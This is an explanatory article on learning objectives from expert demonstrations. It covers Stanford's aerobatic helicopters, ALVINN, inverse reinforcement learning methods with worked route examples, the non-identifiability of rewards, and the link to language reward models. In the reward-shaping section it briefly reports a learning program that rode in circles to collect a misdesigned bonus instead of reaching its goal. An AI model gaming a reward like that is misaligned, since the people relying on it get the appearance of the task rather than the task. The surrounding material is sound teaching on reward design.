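# Learning from Expert Demonstrations in Helicopters, Vehicles and Robots: How Learned Objectives Were Inspected and Corrected, and What Carries Over to Language Reward Models

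## Background: copying an expert's actions or inferring the expert's aim

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a system acquires a skill from recordings of an expert instead of from programmed rules. Some methods copy what the expert did in each situation, while others infer what the expert was trying to achieve and then search for their own way to achieve it. The inferred aim is usually a function that scores situations, which engineers can inspect, test and change. Since the 2000s they have done this for model helicopters, off-road vehicles, cars, route planners and robots. Developers now train language models against learned scoring functions too, so the older work is relevant to finding out what such a function rewards before anyone optimises a system against it.

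### What a recording of a flip contains

In the mid-2000s a group at Stanford University under the computer scientist Andrew Ng set out to make a radio-controlled helicopter fly aerobatics on its own, including a forward flip. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) describe the ideal flip as a 360-degree forward rotation about the helicopter's left-right axis while it stays in place. No helicopter can fly that exactly. When the helicopter is vertical, its rotor pushes sideways and nothing holds it up, so it drops. Once it is upside down, the pilot has to reverse the angle of the blades so that the rotor pushes it back up, while keeping the rotation going. A skilled pilot gets the timing right without working it out in numbers.

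The hard part is specifying a flip that a helicopter can fly. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) explain in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* that the trajectory must both look like a flip and obey the helicopter's physics, and that checking the physics requires an accurate model of the helicopter in every flight condition near that trajectory. In the 2006 work, the target was so far from anything flyable that the optimisation failed to converge. The engineers got round this by starting with an artificial model in which control was trivial and gradually blending in the true physics.

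*Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), a university news release, reports that writing manoeuvres by hand worked for novice-level flips and rolls but failed on the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points straight up and swings from side to side like an upside-down pendulum. According to the release, the group eventually defined "flying well" as whatever an expert radio-control pilot does at an airshow.

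The Stanford group recorded the helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation while the pilot flew, along with four control inputs: two that tilt the helicopter to direct the main rotor's thrust, one for the tail rotor, and one for the blade angle that sets how hard the main rotor pushes. A machine could replay the pilot's stick movements, but this fails as soon as the wind gusts differently. It could instead learn which stick movement the pilot makes in each situation, or estimate the path the pilot was trying to fly, or estimate how the pilot weighs staying in place against using the controls smoothly. The recording also shows how the helicopter responds to its controls, regardless of the pilot's aim, and the group used flight data to learn this too.

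### The basic terms

A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert performing the task, as a sequence of situations (called states) and actions. A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that a system uses to choose its next action. The helicopter's policy takes the current state and outputs four control settings.

A *reward function* scores situations or actions, higher being better. A *cost function* is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that the system tries to keep the total low. Much of the early work builds the reward out of *features*, measured quantities such as the distance to an obstacle or the change in a control input, each with its own weight:

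reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + wₖ × featureₖ

The reward function for the 2006 helicopter had 24 features: squared deviations from the target state, squared control inputs, squared changes in those inputs from one time step to the next, and squared running totals of past error. A reward function can depend only on the features chosen for it, and the weights set how much each one counts. Penalizing changes in the inputs steadies the flight, for example, but it can interfere with flips and rolls, which need some fast changes.

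A *planner* turns a reward or cost function into behaviour by searching for the path or controls that score best under it. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a policy until it achieves a high total reward. Both usually need to predict the results of actions, so engineers build a *simulator*, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. Engineers built the simulator for the 2006 flip from five minutes of flight data, all from upright flight because the sensors were much less accurate upside down.

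A *learned objective* is a reward function, cost function or target trajectory that a program infers from human behaviour or judgements, rather than one that a person writes by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng distinguish their method from earlier work that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features and estimated the weights. They estimated the intended trajectory itself, from several imperfect flights that erred in different ways. In the 2010 account, Abbeel and colleagues typically chose about five good flights out of ten. They still needed a reward function to penalise departures from the inferred trajectory, but a fairly wide range of reward functions worked because the trajectory already contained most of the information about the pilot's aim.

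### Copying and inferring

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to copy the expert's actions. The program receives pairs of situations and actions, and adjusts the policy until it can predict the action from the situation. The usual early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Retellings often merge two stages of the project. In the 1989 paper *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the network without a human driver, using 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct steering curve. In a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he trained it while a person drove, with the live camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the desired output. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles an hour, the network could steer the van at up to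 20 miles an hour, including on parts of the road it had not seen before.

Cloning needs no planner, and it needs a simulator only if the engineer uses one to produce extra examples. It produces only a policy. ALVINN's network turns an image into a steering direction and contains no explicit statement that the middle of the road is good or that a ditch is bad. If the van heads for a ditch, the engineer can collect more examples and train again, but has no stated aim to correct.

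*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good or likely. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to argue for it. A driver weighs following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights confidently. In their experience, engineers adjusted reward functions by hand until the behaviour looked right. Following an expert's recorded path would not work either, because the traffic is different each time. They assumed that the expert is trying, without necessarily succeeding, to maximise a weighted sum of known features, and used the demonstrated driving to look for weights. *Apprenticeship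 learning* is the broader term for learning from demonstrations to perform a task as well as an expert, often by inferring a reward function.

Their case rests on what they call a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Route planning offers some support for this. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system whose learned reward function gives each move from one road segment to the next a score that is the same for every destination. Google can compute the scores once, store them, and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request. A policy would have to specify a separate move at every junction for every possible destination. For the paper's network of 200 million states, a table of the policy would have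 about 200 million times as many entries as a table of the reward function.

The same separation lets an engineer examine the objective apart from the behaviour. The engineer can check what the function scores highly without putting a car on the road, change a weight without changing the planner, or use the same function with a better planner. When the machine misbehaves, the engineer can also ask whether the objective, the simulator or the planner is at fault, a question that has no clear meaning for a cloned policy.

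Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms solve a full planning or reinforcement learning problem at every step of training, which is why the Google paper focuses mostly on scale. The learned reward function may also differ from the expert's, because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng guarantee a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, provided that their features can express it, but they don't guarantee recovering that function. An engineer who treats a learned weight as a fact about the pilot can therefore be wrong even when the helicopter flies well.

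### Three senses of "inspectable"

"Inspectable" may refer to any of three properties of a learned objective, and an objective can have one without the others.

A learned objective may be readable, meaning that a person can say what each parameter refers to. The helicopter's 24 weights are easy to read in this way. But readability depends more on small size and named features than on being an objective, so a policy can be partly readable too. ALVINN's network had only 29 internal units, and Pomerleau printed their connection weights as small pictures. One typical unit was a filter for two roads, one slightly left of centre and one slightly right, with connections to a slight left turn and a slight right turn.

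A learned objective may be *displayable*, meaning that an engineer can compute its output over many situations and show the result in a form people can understand. For vehicles, the usual form is a *cost map*, a picture of the ground in which each cell shows the learned cost of crossing it. For aerobatics, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) accompanied *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* with videos that show the inferred ideal trajectory as a white helicopter among the pilot's time-aligned flights. A display can work even when nobody can read the underlying parameters, but it covers only the situations that someone chose to compute. A patch of ground is also easier to display than a twelve-dimensional helicopter state.

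Or the objective may be *testable*, meaning that engineers can optimise it with a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm and study the behaviour that scores best. For the 2006 flip, Abbeel and colleagues spent about an hour choosing the penalties by hand and got a controller that could flip indefinitely in the simulator. On the real helicopter it oscillated. The pilot's flips did not, so the engineers raised the penalty on changes in the control inputs, which gave them their final controller. Although they had picked every number in the objective themselves, they found the fault only by flying the helicopter. Tests of this kind show what a particular optimiser finds in a particular simulator, and a stronger optimiser or the real world may produce different behaviour.

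An engineer can test a learned objective by optimising it harder and observing the behaviour that results. The engineer can run a cloned policy and watch it, but cannot apply this test, because cloning copies the expert's behaviour without inferring a separate objective to optimise.

### From inverse optimal control to reward models

Control engineers normally choose a performance index and derive the control law that is best under it. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kálmán took the control law as given and asked which performance index it would be best under, a problem called inverse optimal control. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* traces inverse reinforcement learning back to that work. Kálmán started with a control law on paper, whereas later researchers had recordings of people.

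ALVINN followed in 1989 and belongs to the other family, which learns actions without an objective. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the inverse problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour to machine learning. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine skilled behaviour and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Abbeel and Ng (2004) pursued the first, with experiments on grid worlds and simulated highway driving.

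Researchers built field systems between 2006 and 2010. The Stanford helicopters went from four manoeuvres to complete airshows, and by the end the group could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. In the same period, other researchers learned cost functions for off-road vehicles and a four-legged robot, and one group fitted route preferences to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Many of these objectives were weighted sums of features that engineers had chosen and named. From 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues, among others, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can capture interactions between inputs that a weighted sum misses but is much harder to interpret.

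Learned objectives reached language models in the late 2010s. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, on Atari games and simulated robot tasks that included a backflip. Within a few years, others had applied the same idea to text. A *reward model* is a neural network, usually trained on human or AI comparisons, that scores a language model's outputs. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score higher. The reward model is a learned objective in the same sense as the helicopter's, and engineers can display its scores and optimise against them. But it can have billions of parameters, and no engineer chose or named the features they weigh. A *language agent* is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by running code or using tools.

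## How a reward function is computed from demonstrations

An inverse reinforcement learning program takes recordings of an expert and a list of features, and produces a weight for each feature. It chooses initial weights, then repeatedly plans with them, compares the planned behaviour with the expert's, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The main methods, published between 2004 and 2008, differ in how they make the comparison and in what they return. To interpret the weights, an engineer has to know which method produced them and whether it had finished.

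A small invented example keeps the arithmetic short. A driver often travels between the same two places and can take any of three routes.

| Route | Minutes | Km of gravel | Driver's trips out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Mixed | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The driver appears to dislike gravel enough to take a longer trip to avoid it. The two features are trip time in minutes and distance on gravel in kilometres, and the task is to find a weight for each.

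### Feature expectations and the feature gap

Abbeel and Ng wrote the weighted sum of features in a state s as w·φ(s), where w is the list of weights and φ(s) is the list of feature values. A policy's total reward is a sum over time, so the weights can come outside the sum:

expected total reward = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = average of [φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here π is the policy, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later moments count for less. The list μ(π) contains the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature when the policy is in control. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. A program can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the recordings, without knowing the expert's weights.

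For the three routes, with no discounting, the driver averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.1 minutes and 1.1 km of gravel. A policy that chooses a route at random would average 8.33 minutes and 2.33 km. The *feature gap* is the expert's averages minus the current policy's, here +0.77 minutes and −1.23 km. All the methods below except the Bayesian one use some version of this gap to adjust their weights.

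### The 2004 algorithm and its guarantee

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs an estimate of μ_E, a simulator, and a reinforcement learning program that can find the best policy for any weights. It runs as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with the length of w at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
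3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler "projection" version. It tracks the point nearest to μ_E that it has reached by mixing the policies found so far, and uses the difference between μ_E and that point as the next weights.

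Suppose the projection version starts with a policy that always takes the shortcut. The gap is (+2.1, −3.9), which gives the weights for minutes and gravel. The best route under these weights is the paved one. The closest mixture of the shortcut and the paved route averages about 9.28 minutes and 1.21 km, which leaves a gap of about (−0.18, −0.11). The weight on minutes has therefore gone from strongly positive to slightly negative in one round. Under the new weights the mixed route is best, and once the program has all three routes it can combine them 6:3:1 and match the driver exactly. The gap is then zero, and so are any weights computed from it. In this version the weights only direct the search for the next policy.

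The guarantee concerns the policy. Suppose the expert's true weights are w*, with absolute values that add up to no more than 1, and suppose the program has found a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. Then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The left side is the difference in total reward between the learner and the expert, measured by the expert's reward function. This difference is at most ε, even if w* is unknown.

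If no combination of the features can fully express the expert's reward, the learner's possible loss grows with the size of the missing part. For example, if an expert driver slows down near schools but no feature registers schools, the learned policy might not slow down there at all.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that a sufficient number of demonstrations is

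m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 15 features, a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total reward and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 19,000 recordings. It is a worst-case figure, and their experiments managed with far fewer. In a grid world of 128 by 128 cells, where 30% of moves went astray, a handful of demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never got there.

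When the loop ends, the algorithm returns a list of policies. For any true weights, at least one of them is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the expert, but the proof doesn't show which one. The designer can test the policies and pick one, or compute a mixture of them that matches the expert's averages. Using the mixture means drawing one policy at random at the start of each run and following it throughout.

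### Five driving styles on a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng built a driving simulator in which the car travels at a fixed 56 miles an hour, faster than all the other traffic. The car can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded which of these five positions the car was in and how far away the nearest car in the same lane was. One of the two researchers drove in five styles for two minutes each, and the program received one recording of each style, 1,200 samples long. The program ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection.

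The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars, while "right lane nasty" drove off the road on the right and came back to hit them. The fifth driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. These are the weights behind the chosen policies, for the six features that the paper lists:

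| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

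Abbeel and Ng remark that the values generally make intuitive sense, although their theory gives no guarantees about them. In the collision column, for example, the value is negative for the two drivers who avoided cars, positive for the two who aimed at them, and close to zero for the one who ignored them.

Other entries are less trustworthy. The middle-lane driver never entered the left or right lane, so the recording shows no preference between them. The right lane's weight is still nearly twice as negative as the left's, and an engineer would be wrong to read this as a dislike of the right lane. The averages also did not always match closely. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the policy chosen to imitate that style spent 32% there. The researchers had no true reward to score the imitations with, so they judged them by how the driving looked and considered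 all five successful.

### Maximum margin planning

The 2004 method assumes that the demonstrator faces the same decision problem as the program and acts well enough that their average feature totals are worth matching. This is doubtful on a real robot. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell argue that matching is too strict, because almost no single optimal policy reproduces a real expert's feature totals. They also argue that it is too loose, because countless mixtures of policies can reproduce those totals while behaving very differently from one another.

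In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) looked for a cost function that makes a planner reproduce the expert's path, without assuming that the expert was minimising any cost. Each training example is a map, with feature values for every cell, and a path that a person has drawn or driven across it. The designer also supplies a *loss*, which measures how bad it is to enter a given cell when the expert's path does not. The simplest loss is 0 on the expert's path and 1 off it.

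The learned costs must make the expert's path cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the alternative's loss. A path that differs in a few cells can cost almost the same as the expert's, but a path through a different valley must cost much more. With f(path) for the feature totals along a path, the program minimises

w·f(expert) − min over paths [w·f(path) − loss(path)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

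averaged over the examples. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, the program could satisfy any margin by multiplying all the weights by a large number.

In each round of training, the program computes a cost for every cell and subtracts the loss, which temporarily lowers the cost of cells off the expert's path. It then runs an ordinary route-finding algorithm such as A* on the adjusted costs. The program raises the cost of features that the planned path crosses more than the expert's path does, and lowers the cost of features that the expert's path crosses more. This is the feature gap again, except that it compares the expert with a single path, planned using the adjusted costs. If the planner stays on the expert's path even when the cost of other cells has been lowered, it should do so more easily once the adjustment is removed.

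The margin alone doesn't ensure sensible weights. Suppose the driver in the three-route example always took the paved road, and each of the other routes has a loss of 1. The smallest weights that meet the margins are 0.25 per kilometre of gravel and −0.25 per minute. The negative weight favours slower routes, because the only route demonstrated was also the slowest. Ratliff and colleagues allow designers to add constraints, such as requiring the weight on one kind of ground to be at least twice the weight on another. A designer who bars negative weights, which A* could not use anyway, gets 0 per minute and 0.5 per kilometre of gravel.

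Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on satellite images. After training on one demonstrated path that followed a road, the planner used the learned cost map to keep to roads in a part of the image not used for training. Training on a path through the trees instead produced a cost map that led the planner to stay among the trees. Both maps used the same features: five colour classes and smoothed versions of them.

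A second test used laser measurements from a helicopter and compared maximum margin planning with two alternatives. The first was a classifier that predicted the expert's next move. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but the paths built from its predictions were poor. For the second, a trainer labeled regions by hand as low, medium or high cost. The trainer knew the planner, could retrain and check the new results, and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The hand-trained maps looked right, but the planner did significantly worse with them. A cost map can therefore look right and still be a poor objective, because a path depends on small cost differences added up over many cells. The same group later replaced the weighted sum with more flexible functions in a family of algorithms called LEARCH.

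### Maximum entropy and the Pittsburgh taxis

Maximum margin planning has trouble when an expert is inconsistent. If a driver takes three different routes on different days, no cost function makes all three cheaper than the rest by a clear margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best path with a probability for every path:

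P(path) = exp(θ·φ(path)) / Z

Here φ(path) is the list of feature totals along the path, θ is the list of weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ·φ) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths give the same average features as the expert's recordings. The principle is to choose the one with the most entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it favours no path beyond what the averages require. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has exactly the form above.

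Training looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The gradient, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest, is the feature gap:

gradient = expert's average features − model's average features

Training stops when the gap reaches zero. The averages then match, so the 2004 guarantee applies here too. When actions have predictable results, the problem is also convex, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Listing every path would take far too long on a real map, so the program works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each move, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each place.

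Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded more than 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The group divided the traces into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. The model's 22 features were the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. To save time, they restricted the model to a limited set of reasonably good routes, so its probabilities apply only to choices among those routes.

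Given the start and end of a test trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Maximum margin planning reached 75.3%, and a model that chose the fastest road reached 72.4%. The improvement over maximum margin planning was statistically significant. But the fastest-road model came within 6.4 percentage points without learning any preferences, so a good match on routes is weak evidence that each of the 22 weights is right. The researchers converted the weights into seconds, which makes them easier to judge. For example, each additional road segment was equivalent to 1.4 seconds for the drivers.

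In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) found that the published maximum entropy procedure computes the gradient only approximately, and that most public implementations copy this approximation. Ziebart confirmed the flaw to them. They note that the approximation is often good enough for predicting behaviour, but their exact version recovered rewards more accurately.

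Researchers still use this method. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same path formula and gradient. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches feature expectations estimated from samples, alternately updating the reward and the policy.

### Weights partway through training

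Training begins with both weights at zero, so the model gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. The first gradient is the gap computed earlier, about +0.77 for minutes and −1.23 for gravel. Adding a small multiple of it to the weights correctly penalizes gravel but wrongly rewards extra minutes. The driver's trips are longer than average only because the routes without gravel are slower, but the gradient for minutes depends only on the difference in minutes.

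With steps of one tenth of the gradient, training proceeds as follows.

| Steps | Weight on minutes | Weight on gravel | Model's route shares (paved, mixed, shortcut) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | +0.77, −1.23 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.12 | 48%, 32%, 20% | +0.35, −0.56 |
| 7 | +0.15 | −0.25 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 0.00, −0.03 |
| Converged | −0.03 | −0.38 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0, 0 |

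After seven steps the weight on minutes is near its highest value and has the wrong sign, even though the model's route shares are within about two percentage points of the driver's and training looks finished from the behaviour alone. The weight takes more than 200 further steps to fall below zero. The weights on gravel and minutes both still need to fall, but routes with more gravel take fewer minutes, so lowering the two together hardly changes the predictions, and the gap that drives the correction is tiny.

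A weight read midway through training can therefore have the wrong sign even when the behaviour looks right. Programs often stop training once the gap is small enough. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, learned reward weights from recordings of cars at roundabouts, using sampled trajectories in place of the full set. Their program stops training when the length of the gap drops below a threshold. In the three-route example, a threshold of 0.05 would end training after six steps, when the weight on minutes still has the wrong sign, at +0.15. An engineer who plans to read the weights should keep training well after the behaviour has settled, and check that the weights have stopped changing too.

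Even after convergence, the sign of the weight on minutes can depend on one trip in a hundred. If the driver had taken the routes 60, 29 and 11 times in 100 instead of 60, 30 and 10, the weight would converge to +0.06 rather than a negative value, and the driver would seem to prefer slower routes.

### A distribution over reward functions

The methods so far return one set of weights and don't indicate how strongly the data support it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead computes a probability for every possible reward function. In the paper's four-state example, at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour, each placing the reward in a different state, and a method that returned only one would hide the others.

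The calculation has two ingredients. The designer chooses a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before seeing any data. It can treat all rewards within a range as equally likely, or favour functions in which most states are worth nothing. The other ingredient is a model of how the expert acts under a given reward function R:

P(action a in state s, given R) ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a, R))

Q is the total reward the expert would collect by taking the action and behaving optimally from then on. The number α represents confidence in the expert, and a larger α means that the expert is assumed to make fewer mistakes in picking the best action. Multiplying the prior by the probability of all the recorded actions gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward function given those actions.

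Nobody can write the posterior down in full for a realistic problem, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes small moves through the space of reward functions and accepts or rejects each one so that it spends the most time where the posterior is high. They proved that a designer who needs one policy should plan with the average of the sampled reward functions, because expected total reward is linear in the rewards. The average is less useful for inspection, because if half the samples reward one state and half reward another, the average rewards both, even though few of the samples do.

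They also showed that Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm gives the most probable reward function under one particular prior, which favours rewards near zero. A method that returns a single answer can thus contain a prior that nobody chose. In simulations with imperfect experts and up to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than the 2000 algorithm.

Writers sometimes confuse the maximum entropy method with this one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces maximum entropy as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but its formulas define a distribution over paths, with one list of weights. An engineer can use a maximum entropy model to calculate how likely a route is, but not how uncertain a weight is.

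The two methods also model the expert's choices differently. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Bayesian model assigns probabilities at each junction, so it gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each. The layout of the junctions therefore affects what the program infers about the driver. On the taxi data, the junction-based model shared 77.3% of the distance with the drivers' routes, slightly below the maximum entropy figure. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still uses the Bayesian model of choice and extends it to recordings from several experts with different aims. Researchers have also used Bayesian methods to audit language models.

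In the three-route example the driver makes a single choice, so the two models agree when α is 1. If all weights are equally likely beforehand, the posterior is highest at the converged weights, −0.03 for minutes and −0.38 for gravel. But with ten recorded trips, the posterior standard deviation of the weight on minutes is about 1, more than thirty times the size of the weight, so the weight is almost as likely to be positive as negative. Roughly 40,000 trips in the same proportions would be needed to put −0.03 two standard deviations from zero.

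## Why many objectives fit the same demonstrations

With enough recorded trips, an engineer could determine the sign of the weight on minutes. No number of recordings would answer some other questions about an expert's aim, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. *Identifiability* is the extent to which the data single out one reward function.

### Zero, rescaled and shaped rewards

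A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every demonstration because it makes all actions equally good, including the expert's. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy". To address it, they chose the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also added a penalty that favours functions with non-zero rewards in only a few states.

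Rescaling the rewards makes no difference to behaviour. Doubling every reward doubles the total for every route, and the best route stays the best.

A third kind of change is harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and changed the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

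R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a driver starts at A and can reach the destination through B or C, without discounting (γ = 1). The first leg gives a reward of 0 on either route, and the second gives a reward of 10 from B and 6 from C. The potential Φ is −20 at B and zero everywhere else.

| Route | Original rewards | Total | Shaped rewards | Total |
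|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 0, then 10 | 10 | −20, then 30 | 10 |
| Through C | 0, then 6 | 6 | 0, then 6 | 6 |

Someone reading the shaped numbers would think that the driver wants to avoid B, yet the best route still goes through it because the 20 points lost on the way into B come back on the way out. The same cancellation happens at every intermediate stop, so only the potentials of the start and the destination affect the total. Every route has the same start, and Klassen (2016), in slides with the same title as the 1999 paper, adds that without discounting, the final state must have a potential of zero.

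Other bonuses don't cancel out. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 point per step and gets 100 points at the goal. Suppose it also gets 3 points for every step towards the goal, with no extra penalty for moving away. A step forward and a step back then earn 1 point in total, so riding in circles forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learning program did this, circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

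Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, apart from rescaling, potential shaping is the only change to a reward function that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version of the result, from 1975. In a single known environment, many more changes preserve the optimal policy. For example, a driver who always takes the best route will go through B whether the reward at C is 6, 9 or −100.

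### What an imperfect expert's choices reveal

A driver who sometimes takes the worse route reveals more, because how often they take it shows how much worse it is. Under the maximum entropy model, the driver in the example goes through B e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁶) = 98.2% of the time. If all the rewards were doubled, the figure would be 99.97%, so an engineer who knows how random the driver is can detect rescaling. The engineer still cannot detect shaping, because the shaped rewards also give 98.2%.

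Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open. They assumed an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, with a known weight λ on that bonus. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces that policy with those numbers as the value of each state:

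f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

Many objectives fit the same demonstrations because the reward function has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With 1,000 states and 5 actions in each, it has 5,000 unknowns. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only 4,000 independent values, leaving 1,000 unknowns undetermined.

Setting all the free numbers to zero leaves only the logarithm of how often the expert takes each action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls this the log-policy representative of all the equivalent reward functions. In the example, with λ = 1, the reward is −0.02 for turning towards B, −4.02 for turning towards C, and zero for the rest of both trips. These rewards fit the driver's behaviour perfectly, but an engineer would learn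 from them only how often the driver took each turn.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as a robot's position and speed. The data there determine the reward function only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in cases that the expert never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the problem comes from the model of behaviour, so a better estimation method cannot remove it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a rule that selects one of the equivalent functions and derives error bounds for that function. A tight bound means that the program has estimated the selected function accurately, but the expert's own reward function may be quite different.

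When several players interact, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to recover a reward function that preserves their strategic behaviour, rather than the exact reward function. Observing a single fixed pair of policies is sometimes not enough to find even such a function.

### Comparisons between recordings

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown about an objective given unlimited demonstrations, and what remains unknown given unlimited human choices between pairs of recordings.

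If people compare complete recordings and make more mistakes when the total rewards are close, their choices cannot distinguish the original rewards from shaped ones. Comparisons of short fragments can reveal the difference. Someone comparing only the drive from A to B with the drive from A to C would choose each half the time under the original rewards, but almost always choose C under the shaped ones. This works only if people judge a fragment by the reward within it and ignore where it leads.

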